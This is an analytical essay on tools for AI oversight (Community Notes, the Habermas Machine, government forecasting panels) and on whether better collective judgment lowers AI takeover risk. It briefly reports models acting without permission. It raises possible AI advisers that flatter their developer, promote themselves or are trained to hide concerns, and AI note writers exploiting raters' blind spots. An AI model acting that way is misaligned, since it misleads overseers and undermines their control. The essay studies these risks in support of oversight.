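A tool improves oversight only if someone builds it, officials consult it, they trust it enough to take an unwelcome answer seriously, and the answer changes a decision. Consulting it can require a budget, a security clearance and a dedicated staff member. Suppose the regulator's forecasting panel puts the chance of serious harm from a release at 12 percent, when everyone had assumed 3 percent. If the minister has already announced the release date and won't move it, the forecast won't affect the decision. Officials can also trust a tool that is unreliable.

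Two of the best-documented tools come from outside government. Community Notes operates on a large social network, and researchers have tested the Habermas Machine on several thousand people.

### How Community Notes chooses what to show

Community Notes is the fact-checking system of the social network X. It began in January 2021 as Birdwatch, when X was still called Twitter. Volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. A program then uses the ratings to select which notes everyone sees.

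In the first version, a note appeared if at least 84 percent of its ratings were helpful. A large group of like-minded people could meet that standard by themselves. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the replacement that they built at Twitter. It predicts each rating as

μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

where μ is the general mean, i_u is how generous the rater is, and i_n is how helpful the note is. The last term multiplies the rater's viewpoint by the note's. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) explains viewpoints as positions on a line with zero in the middle, so that raters and notes fall into two camps. The product is positive when a rater and a note are in the same camp and negative when they are not. Nobody tells the program who belongs where. It works out the positions from past ratings, and they turn out to match left and right in politics fairly closely.

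The program computes the values that best reproduce the ratings, with a penalty for large values. In the 2022 version, the penalty on the first three terms was five times the penalty on viewpoints, so the program attributes ratings to viewpoint as far as possible before attributing them to a note's helpfulness. A note appears only if its own term, i_n, reaches 0.40.

Suppose the general mean is 0.2, all raters are equally generous (i_u = 0), and each has a viewpoint of either +0.8 or −0.8. Two notes each receive eight helpful ratings, which count as 1, and two unhelpful ones, which count as 0, so a majority vote would treat them alike. All eight supporters of the first note are in the +0.8 camp, and both opponents are in the other. A note viewpoint of 0.625 and a note term of 0.3 reproduce these ratings exactly, because 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 1 and 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 0. That note term is too low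 for the note to appear. The second note has five raters from each camp, and four in each find it helpful. Its ratings don't depend on viewpoint, so the note term has to be 0.6 to reach the average rating of 0.8, and the note appears. The penalties would lower both scores somewhat without changing either result.

### What the notes change

Community Notes avoids the step at which many government tools fail, because no official has to act on a note once it has enough support. In a randomised test, Wojcik and colleagues found that users who saw notes on posts were 25 to 34 percent less likely to like or share those posts than users who did not.

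Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, followed 40,078 posts from the spring of 2023. They compared each post that received a note with a weighted mix of posts that never got one but had spread in the same way until the note appeared. Notes cut later reposts by 46.1 percent, but reposts over the post's whole life by only 11.6 percent. These figures imply that about three-quarters of the sharing happened before the note appeared.

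Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2024) estimated that community notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by 62 percent (*Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media*). But according to *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025), another analysis by the same researchers found no effect on engagement with misinformation. Delay probably explains much of the conflict, since a note can work well on the people who see it but appear too late to reach most of the audience.

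Estimates of the typical delay are similar. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) reports a median of 15.3 hours from a post to its first helpful note, and a mean of 65.7 hours because some notes take many days. *Community Notes Across Platforms* (Arora, Aouidef and Goel, 2026) cites a median of 18.1 hours, while a typical post gets half its reposts within 6.25 hours. Most notes never appear. Among health notes, *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) found that 87.9 percent never gathered enough ratings for a verdict. The median wait was 10.4 hours for someone to write the first note and another 7.2 hours for the verdict.

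Reusing notes when a claim comes up again can save time. Arora and colleagues took 340 claims that had received notes on X and found 140 of them on Bluesky. Of the matching Bluesky posts, 48 percent appeared after a helpful note already existed. When their automatic matching system attached a note, it was right about 73 percent of the time, so a person would still have to check its choices. A regulator could similarly keep its findings on one model's safeguards where staff assessing the next model will see them.

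### When AI writes the notes

AI can shorten the first wait because it can draft a note within minutes. In June 2025, *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* proposed that both AI systems and people write notes, while only people rate them. Members of X's team helped write the proposal, and in September X let outside developers connect AI note writers.

*Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that by June 2026 one AI system was writing 41 percent of all proposed notes and 52 percent of those that appeared. Miller, Baxter and colleagues built that system and all work on Community Notes, so they are assessing their own product. The daily number of helpful notes rose by 86 percent between the arrival of the first AI writer and September. Among posts with a helpful note, 42 percent had notes only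 from AI and 30 percent had notes only from people, so the AI seems to have added to human work more than it replaced it.

A smaller test shows how much the rules for using a tool can affect its results. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran their own AI writer on X for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 by people on the same posts. Raters across the political spectrum preferred the AI's notes, though the advantage was smaller on the right and at both extremes. But X displayed 13 percent of the AI's notes, compared with 18 percent of the human ones. X gave AI writers a post only after enough users had flagged it, so their notes tended to come later and collect fewer ratings. When Li and Bakker counted only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI's notes scored slightly higher. An agency could similarly underrate an AI adviser if it gave the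 adviser documents later than it gave them to human staff.

Ratings are now the scarce resource, since a note needs about ten to appear and the raters are volunteers. Miller and colleagues' system saves raters' time by predicting which notes will fail and deleting them, sometimes after only three ratings. It also trains on notes that earlier raters found helpful. This makes the system efficient at winning raters' approval, which is also the only test its notes have to pass. If raters have a blind spot, the AI may learn to write notes with flaws they miss.

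### The Habermas Machine

Community Notes measures whether people in different camps accept a note that someone else wrote. Researchers at Google DeepMind built the Habermas Machine to write a statement that a divided group will accept. They named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that people reasoning together under ideal conditions would reach agreement.

Each round takes about 15 minutes and usually has five participants, who never speak to each other. Each participant privately writes a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many possible group statements. A second model predicts how each participant would rank them, and a voting rule combines the predicted rankings to choose the best drafts. The participants then rank these drafts themselves and write criticisms of the winner. The system revises the statement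 in the same way, and the group ranks the new versions.

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested the system with 5,734 people in Britain (*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, 2024). In one experiment, 75 groups compared a statement from the machine with one from a human mediator, and participants preferred the machine's 56 percent of the time. Outside judges also found its statements clearer and more informative. The human mediators were ordinary participants with some training and the promise of a bonus, so the result does not show that the machine beats professionals. The machine's bigger advantage may be speed, since it takes seconds to write a statement that would take a mediator minutes.

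Participants' criticisms improved the statements. In three further groups, participants preferred the revised statement to the first one 64 to 68 percent of the time. In another experiment, people ranked revisions that took account of the criticisms above revisions that did not, so they were not just rewarding the newest version. Groups also ended up less divided, which did not happen when people exchanged opinions without a mediator. Results were similar in a virtual citizens' assembly whose members reflected the British population.

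Critics doubt that agreement of this kind means much. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) argues that the experiments cannot distinguish a group that reasoned its way to common ground from one that accepted a skilful wording. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports an objection from the critic Volpe that Habermas himself never made consensus the goal of discussion, and a worry that such systems hide political choices inside technical ones, such as which voting rule to use.

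Tessler and colleagues found that the revised statements gave dissenters more weight than their numbers alone would have. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) points out that this average result doesn't guarantee a minority any influence in a particular group, and proposes voting rules that would. Other AI tools may do worse, since *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) cites evidence that AI summaries of public comments systematically leave out minority views.

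Nobody knows yet whether the method works for large groups. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) suggests dividing 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then combining the tables in two further stages. Tessler, Evans and colleagues admit that large groups might produce bland statements. That would be a serious flaw for an AI regulator. A safety group that wants a six-month delay and a company that wants to release tomorrow could both endorse "responsible release with appropriate monitoring", leaving the regulator no closer to a decision.

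### Agreement is not accuracy

Neither tool measures whether its output is true. Community Notes favors notes that people in both camps find helpful, and the Habermas Machine favors statements that a group endorses. Tessler and colleagues write in a 2026 paper that the machine was deliberately designed without addressing the quality of the information people bring. If all five participants believe the same false claim about a model's safeguards, even a perfect mediator will include it in the statement.

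The two goals can still coincide. Miller and colleagues cite a study of notes on COVID-19 and vaccines in which 97 percent were entirely accurate. People who disagree about politics will often reject each other's errors, so their agreement is better evidence than agreement among people who share the same politics. But it doesn't protect against mistakes that both camps make, and the public may make many of the same mistakes about a new AI system.

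Rewarding raters for agreement can also damage the evidence a rating system depends on. In September 2022, Community Notes began to score raters by how often they matched the final verdict, and new members had to reach a minimum score before writing notes. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed raters' viewpoints before and after the change. The smaller camp fell from 41.6 to 36.2 percent of raters, and its remaining members moved closer to the centre. Controversial topics also attracted fewer notes relative to other topics.

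Twitter changed owners in October 2022, which makes it hard to attribute all of this to the new rule. But Alimohammadi and colleagues found that people who had been rating before the change shifted more than newcomers did, which supports their explanation. They propose giving more weight to raters whose judgments are consistent after accounting for their viewpoint and generosity, even if they often disagree with the majority. This method predicted future ratings better than the existing one, though that doesn't show it is better at finding the truth.

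Regulators should score advisers against outcomes whenever outcomes are available, because people who expect to be scored on how well they match a committee will try to guess what it will say.

### The record inside governments

Governments have tried both forecasting and online deliberation, and accuracy has seldom decided what happened to the projects. In July 2003 the US Defense Department cancelled a planned prediction market on events in the Middle East a day after two senators denounced it as betting on terrorism.

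The US intelligence agencies' classified prediction market, which researchers compared with the Good Judgment Project, got further. It opened in 2010, and thousands of staff could use it, but the agencies closed it in 2020. Its forecasts were reasonably accurate, and the trouble seems to have come at the later steps. Forecasting was voluntary work on top of an analyst's job, so analysts had little to gain from taking part, and their superiors could ignore the results because the market's probabilities were not a normal part of the reports that reached policymakers.

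Britain started its own forecasting platform, Cosmic Bazaar, in the same year. The Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister, runs it for civil servants. *The Economist* reported in 2021 that 1,300 people from 41 government departments and several allied countries had made more than 10,000 forecasts in its first year, though only about 200 took part regularly. Participants used only public information, so the platform could draw on many departments without the restrictions of a classified system. This is good evidence that officials will consult such a tool, but public evidence that its forecasts have changed decisions is much harder to find.

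The clearest case of a tool that did change decisions comes from Taiwan. Volunteer programmers set up vTaiwan in 2014 and 2015 with the support of a government minister. vTaiwan used Polis, software that groups people by how they vote on one another's statements and highlights the statements that several groups support. In 2015 it asked drivers, passengers and others about Uber. They agreed on points such as proper insurance and fair treatment of taxi drivers, and the government drew on these points in new rules the following year. By 2018 vTaiwan had taken up 26 issues, and its organisers said the government had acted on about 80 percent of them.

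Use of vTaiwan was already declining by then. No law required ministries to bring questions to it or respond to its conclusions, its first sponsor had left office, and much of the work depended on unpaid volunteers. By contrast, on Join, Taiwan's official petition site, the responsible ministry must reply to any petition with 5,000 signatures. This stops the ministry from quietly ignoring the petition, though it doesn't have to agree.

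People who run such projects describe similar obstacles. *Human/AI Collective Intelligence for Deliberative Democracy* (De Liddo, Anastasiou and Buckingham Shum, 2026) reports on workshops with 35 people from civic groups and other organisations involved in policymaking. Participants said that policymakers have to understand how a group reached its conclusion before they can trust it, and that new tools have to fit in with existing ones and with the bodies that make decisions. The participants want the tools to succeed, so officials who have never tried one might give different reasons for not adopting them.

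The record suggests a few inexpensive rules, none of which needs better software. The regulator could make forecasting part of some people's paid work, put the panel's probability on the first page of every release decision, and require anyone who overrules the panel to write down why.

### How long adoption takes

Even successful adoption may be too slow. The table compares some of these changes with the speed of AI and with one plan for overseeing it:

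| Change | Approximate time |
|---|---|
| From the proposal for AI-written notes to one AI system writing most of the notes that appear on X | 12 months |
| From a clear deficit to a near tie between the best bots and the Pros on Metaculus | 17 months |
| From passage of a draft US law on AI to the start of most of its measures | 18 months |
| From the first Birdwatch pilot to Meta's first tests of similar notes | 4 years |
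| From the end of the Good Judgment Project's tournament to the start of Cosmic Bazaar | 5 years |

The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies. Transformer described the bill, which is still a discussion draft, in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). If Congress passed it in January 2027, most of its measures would start in mid-2028. A forecasting method that an agency chose during drafting could be out of date before the first evaluators arrived.

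X moved quickly because one company owned the network, the rating program and the rule for showing notes. It also had years of ratings and many volunteers before it first let AI write notes. A government agency rarely has that much control, since it may need a new law, a budget and the consent of other departments.

An agency can start a small forecasting panel under its existing powers within weeks, but passing a law that gives the panel's findings legal force takes much longer. This is a reason to start the panel first, so that it has a track record by the time anyone has to act on its advice. The law could also require the agency to use whichever method has scored best on recent questions, rather than name a particular tool.

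Large institutions can adopt a tool before the evidence on it is settled, so fast adoption does not prove that a tool is good. Meta ended third-party fact-checking in the United States when it introduced its own version of Community Notes, while researchers still disagreed about how much X's original version reduced the spread of false posts.

### Better tools, and the danger of trusting the wrong one

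Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) describes five tools that could help the public and officials decide what to believe:

- Notes like those on X would appear beside misleading material anywhere on the internet.
- A program would highlight sentences that persuade by misleading, or that misrepresent the work they cite.
- Public figures and organisations would have visible records of how often their claims and predictions were right.
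- Tests of AI systems would check for flattery, manipulation and bias towards the company that made them.
- Readers could trace any claim back to its original evidence.

The fourth would help the AI regulator most directly. One proposed test changes only which company a question is about. If an AI adviser judges a safety failure more gently when its own developer is responsible, the regulator has found a bias that a forecasting score would probably not show.

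Forethought thinks that early versions of most of these tools are already feasible, and that cost matters less than adoption. It estimates that an AI-written note on a short post would cost between 1 and 10 cents, which is trivial if thousands of people read it. Highlighting is more expensive. A person reads about 600 sentences in an hour, and running five checks of 1,000 tokens (short pieces of text) on each sentence would use 3 million tokens, costing at least a dollar and perhaps hundreds. An agency could afford this for a company's safety report, but few people would pay for it on everything they read.

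Most people will not go looking for such tools. Forethought therefore suggests building them into websites and browsers, or giving them to experts whose work others rely on. It compares the second approach to weather satellites, which improve everyone's forecasts although hardly anyone looks at the data. Giving the tools to experts seems more promising for AI oversight, because they could make a difference even if only a few hundred officials, journalists and auditors used them.

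The larger hope is that people would lie less if they expected others to notice. Forethought contrasts societies in which honesty usually benefits people with societies in which lying is so common that nobody punishes it, and thinks good tools could help move a society towards the first kind. It offers no measurements to support this. People with poor records would have strong reasons to attack the tools, sue their makers, or promote rival ones.

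People could also settle on the wrong tool, which Forethought calls "trust lock-in". Widely used tools gain trust, which brings them more users, so an early but mediocre tool could keep its position after better ones arrive. An AI tool could strengthen this effect by recommending itself and disparaging its rivals. A regulator that had written one company's AI adviser into its procedures might struggle to replace it, particularly if staff had come to depend on it.

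This could be a reason to wait for better tools, but Forethought argues that some tool will be first in any case, and that if careful developers hold back, less careful ones will take the advantage. That is a convincing argument against a delay by careful developers alone, but a weaker one against a delay that applies to all developers, because the first tool to win trust would then come later and probably be better. An agency can impose that kind of delay on itself by refusing to rely on any AI adviser until several have passed its tests, though it cannot stop the public from choosing one earlier.

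The history of Community Notes gives some grounds for optimism. It replaced its original voting rule within about two years and later allowed AI writers, and X kept it throughout. Because X publishes the ratings and the program, Alimohammadi and colleagues could rerun the program, find a possible fault and test an alternative, but they could not make X adopt it. A government buying an AI adviser has more leverage before it signs the contract, so it should ask then for open records, the right to run its own tests, and a date on which the contract ends unless the adviser has outscored its rivals.

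## Whether better judgment would make AI safer or only faster

A differential strategy has to increase protection more than it increases danger, so the sixth premise is that better judgment makes AI development safer, not just faster. This premise could be false if people see the danger clearly and carry on anyway, or if better reasoning speeds up building AI as much as it improves checking it.

### The claim about unforced errors

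In Forethought's 2024 essay on AI and epistemics, Lukas Finnveden argues that most of the risk of AI takeover, in which AI systems seize power from people, comes from "unforced errors". His reasoning is that almost nobody with power wants a takeover, but many powerful people underestimate how likely it is. Finnveden would more than halve his estimate of the risk if people were going to have reasonable, well-calibrated beliefs about it.

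This is one researcher's estimate, and it assumes that better methods would bring people closer to the truth about this particular risk, which is hard to know. In the Forecasting Research Institute's follow-up study, for example, a worried group and a sceptical group gave very different estimates of the danger from AI. If a well-run panel sided with the sceptics, officials would trust it and be reassured. That would do little harm if the sceptics were right, but it would make things worse if the worried group were right.

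### Dividing the risk by cause

Suppose an AI disaster can have three causes. A company may release a dangerous system because it believes the system is safe. It may know the danger but go ahead because a rival would otherwise release one first. Or everyone may be careful and willing to wait, but the best available safety methods fail because nobody has solved the technical problem.

Better judgment acts directly only on mistaken beliefs. If they account for a share m of the total risk R, and better judgment prevents a fraction e of the disasters they would cause, the remaining risk is

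R × (1 − m × e)

With a total risk of 10 percent, three invented sets of shares give very different results:

| Mistaken belief | Conflicting incentives | No technical solution | Risk left if judgment prevents half of the mistakes | Risk left if it prevents all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 25% | 15% | 7.0% | 4.0% |
| 30% | 40% | 30% | 8.5% | 7.0% |
| 10% | 50% | 40% | 9.5% | 9.0% |

Better judgment alone could halve the risk only if mistaken beliefs cause at least half of it. Even if they cause 60 percent, better judgment would have to prevent five out of six mistakes. No method in the forecasting tournaments removed that much error.

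This division is too simple, though, because one disaster can have several causes. A company without a technical solution does harm only if it builds the system anyway, perhaps because it underestimates the risk and also fears a rival. Correcting either the belief or the incentive might then prevent the disaster. The shares of risk that each remedy could prevent can therefore add up to more than 100 percent, which makes Finnveden's estimate easier to defend than it appears from the table.

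### Two cases from 2026

Two events at Anthropic show what can happen when people recognise the danger. First, the company changed its safety policy. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, it had committed to pause developing and deploying models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before they reached the next level of capability. In February 2026 it replaced that commitment with one set of safeguards that it plans to adopt whatever others do, and a more ambitious set that it recommends for the whole industry.

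Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others went on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). An executive also said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic did not say that it now thought the danger was smaller.

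The second case began in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's work on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), publicly agreed that AI could kill everyone and put the chance above 10 percent within a decade. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that Hubinger also said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, said companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Anthropic was then preparing to go public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion.

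These cases count against the idea that recognising the danger is enough to make a developer stop. Development sped up even though researchers already recognised the danger. Nolan points to a 2022 survey in which the typical machine-learning researcher gave a 10 percent chance to human extinction, or something similarly bad, from losing control of AI.

Recognition had some effect, but it was limited. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking for tools to slow automated AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic took steps to pause training while they investigated incidents in which their models had acted without permission. But OpenAI began training a much more powerful model on 28 August.

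Some of what looks like an incentive problem may also be a mistaken belief. Coxon described Anthropic as racing on the theory that no rival would be as responsible. A panel could examine that theory, because it is partly a forecast about how rivals would behave and how much safer the world would be if Anthropic led. The company has a strong financial interest in believing the theory, which is a good reason for somebody else to choose the panel.

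### What shared judgment could change

Anthropic (2026) gives another reason for its change of policy, one that supports the strategy. The company had hoped that when a model crossed a dangerous threshold, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act. But the evidence was unclear. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not prove that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous. Anthropic writes that its own uncertainty made its case to outsiders weak.

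On this reading, the company lacked a judgment that its rivals and the government would also accept. An invented example shows how much such a judgment might matter. Two AI companies each choose whether to race or slow down. The chance of a takeover is 20 percent if both race, 15 percent if only one does, and 5 percent if both slow down. If there is no takeover, a company that races alone wins, one that slows alone loses, and two companies that do the same thing each win half the time. Winning is worth 1, losing is worth 0, and a takeover is worth −5 to both. The table gives a company's expected result when it knows the true risks, and when it believes they are only a tenth as large:

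| What the companies do | Knows the true risks | Believes they are a tenth as large |
|---|---|---|
| Both slow down | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| This company races alone | 0.10 | 0.91 |
| Both race | −0.60 | 0.39 |
| This company slows alone | −0.75 | −0.08 |

A company that underestimates the risk prefers to race no matter what its rival does. A company that knows the true risk prefers to slow down if its rival does too, but still prefers to race if its rival races. Accurate beliefs therefore make a stable agreement possible, but they aren't enough to produce one. Each company also has to expect the other to slow down, which is more likely if the danger is common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it and knows that the others know it.

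Private worry does not create common knowledge. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports Coxon's claim that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private. If Coxon is right, a credible public estimate could affect even people whose minds it doesn't change, by creating that common knowledge.

The example depends heavily on how bad a takeover is compared with losing the race. If a takeover counts as −1 instead of −5, both companies race even with accurate beliefs, although both would do better if both slowed down. With these probabilities, the agreement holds without enforcement only if a takeover counts as −3.75 or worse. Finnveden calls this kind of race, in which the prize seems about as important as the catastrophe, the other significant source of takeover risk. Better judgment alone doesn't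 end such a race. Somebody also has to verify that each company has slowed down and penalise any that hasn't.

Governments can do that, and Finnveden expects a government that saw a significant chance of takeover to stop the race inside its own borders. Races between countries would remain, but in a footnote to the Forethought essay, Finnveden is fairly optimistic that these would stop too if everyone involved put the chance of takeover at 20 percent or more. No evidence supports that particular threshold. Hubinger's estimate starts at 10 percent, which the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton called "a not unreasonable estimate", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that the opportunities of AI, not its risks, were driving many political decisions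 in 2025 and 2026. The two cases therefore show that worried developers keep building, but not what worried governments would do.

Finnveden uses the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of proposed laws for the US Congress, as a model for a trusted public source. In a survey of economists, more than 30 agreed that it had issued credible forecasts for both parties' proposals, and none disagreed. This shared judgment is encouraging, but Congress has kept running large deficits even while accepting the office's figures.

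People may also accept a method more readily before they know its results, because they expect it to support what they already believe. A regulator that wants companies to respect its panel should therefore agree with them on the panel's membership and rules well before a contested release.

AI advisers could play the same role, if people can trust them. *Good AI epistemics as an offramp from the intelligence explosion* compares AI development to a river with a waterfall ahead, and suggests that a sound AI adviser might warn decision-makers in time. But it also notes that developers have an incentive to train their systems not to express concerns about AI development. If an adviser never warned against its developer's plans, decision-makers couldn't tell whether it had found no danger or had been trained not to mention it.

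### Bostrom's argument about cognitive enhancement

Better reasoning can also help people build AI. A company could use a well-trained panel to pick the most promising of five research projects, and so build a more powerful system sooner. Nick Bostrom considered this objection in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He focused mainly on biological enhancement, such as genetic selection for intelligence, but wrote that most of his remarks apply equally to other ways of improving individual or collective reasoning.

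His argument has roughly these steps:

1. People who think better make faster progress on everything, including both AI and the control problem, which is how to keep a superintelligent system from acting against human interests.
2. If everything sped up equally, the same events would happen in the same order, only sooner.
3. The danger of creating superintelligence depends mostly on how well people have prepared, and not on how many years they wait. Bostrom calls this a step risk, and compares it to a minefield, which is no safer to cross at twice the speed. A state risk, such as the risk of an asteroid strike, builds up for as long as people remain exposed to it.
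4. Preparation has two parts: the progress people have made on the control problem by the time superintelligence arrives, and the skill they have at that moment to use the best solutions and improvise the rest.
5. Better thinking clearly increases the skill.
6. It need not reduce the progress. If there is less time only because people are thinking faster, they get the same work done in a shorter period.
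7. It may even increase the progress, for two reasons. The control problem probably depends more on exceptional reasoning, and less on trial and error, than building AI does. More capable people are also more likely to see that the problem matters.

Bostrom tentatively concluded that cognitive enhancement is desirable, considering only the risks of an intelligence explosion. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a university seminar's reconstruction of his book, uses the principle of differential development to argue both for and against slowing cognitive enhancement. The principle supports slowing enhancement if it is mainly a path to superintelligence and opposes slowing it if it mainly helps people prepare, so the principle can't settle the question without evidence about which effect is larger.

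A little algebra shows which facts matter. Suppose better judgment multiplies the speed of AI research by a and the speed of safety research by b. AI then arrives in 1/a of the time, so the safety work finished by then changes by a factor of

b / a

Suppose that without better judgment, AI would arrive in ten years with 60 percent of the necessary safety work done. If better judgment speeds up AI research by 10 percent and safety research by 30 percent, AI arrives after 9.1 years with 71 percent of that work done. If it instead speeds up AI research by 30 percent and safety research by 10 percent, AI arrives after 7.7 years with only 51 percent done.

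Some preparation can't go faster however well people think. Treaties take time to negotiate, and institutions learn from experience. If a share w of the preparation takes a fixed number of years, the factor becomes

(w + (1 − w) × b) / a

With half the preparation in that category, the 71 percent in the favourable case falls to 63, barely above the original 60. Safety research would then have to speed up by 20 percent to offset a 10 percent speedup in AI research. Bostrom acknowledged that better thinking may only "burn the fuse faster" when a challenge calls for learning from experience, but he thought the control problem was mostly not like that.

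The seventh step looks weaker now than it did in 2014. Much current safety research consists of experiments on existing AI models, such as the trials of debate, so it too relies on trial and error. It is also less clear that pure reasoning does little to help build AI. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI-driven progress to be fastest in fields that people can advance through reasoning or simulation, including computer science. The events of 2026 suggest that capable people do see that the problem matters, but that this changes their employers' plans only a little.

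Better collective judgment is easier to direct toward safety than the genetic enhancement in Bostrom's example, which would benefit AI engineers as well as safety researchers. A trained panel or an AI adviser can go to a regulator first, and somebody can choose which questions it works on.

### Understanding and building

Finnveden's distinction between understanding the world and building technology is a proposal for raising b more than a. Of the four differences the essay lists, Finnveden considers quick feedback and precise mathematics the most important because they change how people have to work. An engineer with quick feedback can try many ideas until one succeeds, or train a system that nobody understands to solve the problem. A precise mathematical theory is usually easy to check. Someone judging whether a release will destabilise relations between two countries has neither advantage,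 so they need intuitions good enough to trust, even though these come from only a few past cases or from other fields.

Methods for reasoning well without quick feedback should therefore help regulators more than programmers. The need for them may also be growing. AI has advanced fastest in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so people's ability to build AI is probably already growing faster than their understanding of it.

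But Finnveden grants exceptions to all four differences, and some of them weaken the argument. Forecasting elections is a form of understanding in which feedback arrives on schedule. Choosing which large training run to pay for counts as building, but a company may get only one attempt, must weigh messy evidence, and has to correct for internal politics. Good forecasting helps with this kind of decision. Much technical safety work is also building, so it would fall behind if a method helped only with understanding.

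The methods themselves also differ in how far they help both sides. These classifications are a matter of judgment:

| Method | Use in oversight | Use in building AI |
|---|---|---|
| A forecasting panel | Estimating the harm a release might do | Predicting which research will pay off |
| Debate and similar checks | Finding flaws that reviewers would miss | Training systems on tasks that developers could not score before |
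| AI forecasters | Cheap estimates on many questions | Considerable, if the work improves the underlying model |
| Tests of AI advisers for bias | Knowing which advice to discount | Little |

Debate is the hardest of these to classify. Finnveden counts such methods as differential because they help most where feedback is poor, and because they let people use knowledge that an AI system might otherwise use only for its own purposes. But they could also make the system a more valuable product and attract more investment.

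AI forecasters raise a problem that Bostrom calls a technology coupling, in which speeding up a good technology makes no sense because it also speeds up a dangerous one. Finnveden applies similar reasoning to a project to test long-range forecasts using a model with no knowledge of the past century. Training that model would require large amounts of artificial text. Finnveden does not recommend working on how to train models on such text, because it would be so useful for AI in general that advancing it might do more harm than good. Methods that involve only people avoid this coupling. A 45-minute course in probability, for example, would speed up AI only through what its students go on to build.

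Nielsen doubts that anyone can sort technologies this way in advance. Brain-computer interfaces are his closest parallel to tools for better judgment. Some well-informed people consider them obviously protective because they might help people keep up with AI, while others consider them obviously dangerous because a company or government might use them to influence or dominate people. Even a vaccine can become a weapon if its owner denies it to an enemy. By the same reasoning, an excellent AI adviser that only one government or company can consult might threaten everyone else.

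Nielsen also points out that the differential approach tries to solve the problems of technology with more technology, which shifts power towards the people who understand it. That objection applies much more to using AI advisers than to training committees. Nielsen wonders whether prediction markets could help evaluate which work reduces risk. Such a market would need to be about some part of that question that can eventually be settled.

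### Who should get the tools first

If a tool's effect depends on its user, the order in which people get it matters. Finnveden most wants AI companies and governments to make well-informed decisions when AI first becomes able to transform the economy. If the tools are very powerful, several groups that can check one another, including opposition parties, should get them at about the same time. Finnveden thinks quick access for the wider public also seems good, once developers have removed any dangerous abilities.

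AI companies could probably improve the accuracy of their judgments the most. They have the strongest models, the test results and the staff, and they make the first decision about each release. They are also the most likely to use better judgment to develop AI faster. A safety team that learns to predict which models will misbehave can work closely with the team deciding what to train next, and perhaps use the same forecasting system.

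Governments have less information than AI companies but can change the incentives, since they can bind every company at once. They also have fewer ways to speed up AI by reasoning better, unless they run their own AI projects. The same improvement in judgment therefore seems more likely to reduce risk at a regulator than in a company's research department. Even so, Finnveden weakly favors developing the tools outside government first, because working with officials involves more friction.

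The public can't stop a training run directly, but voters' beliefs affect what a government dares to do. A minister would find it hard to defend an expensive delay to people who had never heard of the danger. Tools that improve the public's judgment could therefore help indirectly, but this may take too long.

This suggests funding regulators, independent evaluators and the safety staff of AI companies, in roughly that order. A funder could also attach conditions. For example, it might offer a company a free forecasting panel for release decisions if the company agrees to publish the forecasts and not to use the panel for research planning. The limit on research planning would be hard to enforce, because people take what they learn in one meeting into the next.

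### Other uses of the same effort

The people and money could go instead to technical safety research or to slowing AI development. To compare the three, let s be the chance that a technical solution exists when it is needed, u the chance that companies then use it properly, and h the chance that they hold back if there is no solution. The chance of a safe outcome is

s × u + (1 − s) × h

With s at 40 percent, u at 70 and h at 20, this comes to 40 percent. Suppose each use of the effort could raise the chances it affects by ten points:

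| Use of the effort | What it changes | Chance of a safe outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Technical safety research | A solution exists: 40% to 50% | 45% |
| Slowing development | Companies hold back without one: 20% to 30% | 46% |
| Better judgment | Companies use a solution properly: 70% to 80%, and hold back without one: 20% to 30% | 50% |

Better judgment comes out ahead here only because the example assumes that the same spending buys two improvements instead of one. If it raised each chance by four percentage points instead of ten, the result would be 44 percent, lower than the other two. Nobody knows how much a given sum would change any of these numbers.

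The formula is more useful for showing how the three depend on one another. The value of technical research is proportional to u − h. If competition led companies to use a solution only 30 percent of the time, ten more points of technical progress would add only one point of safety. If there is no solution, better judgment can help only by leading people to hold back, and the incentives to go ahead are then at their strongest.

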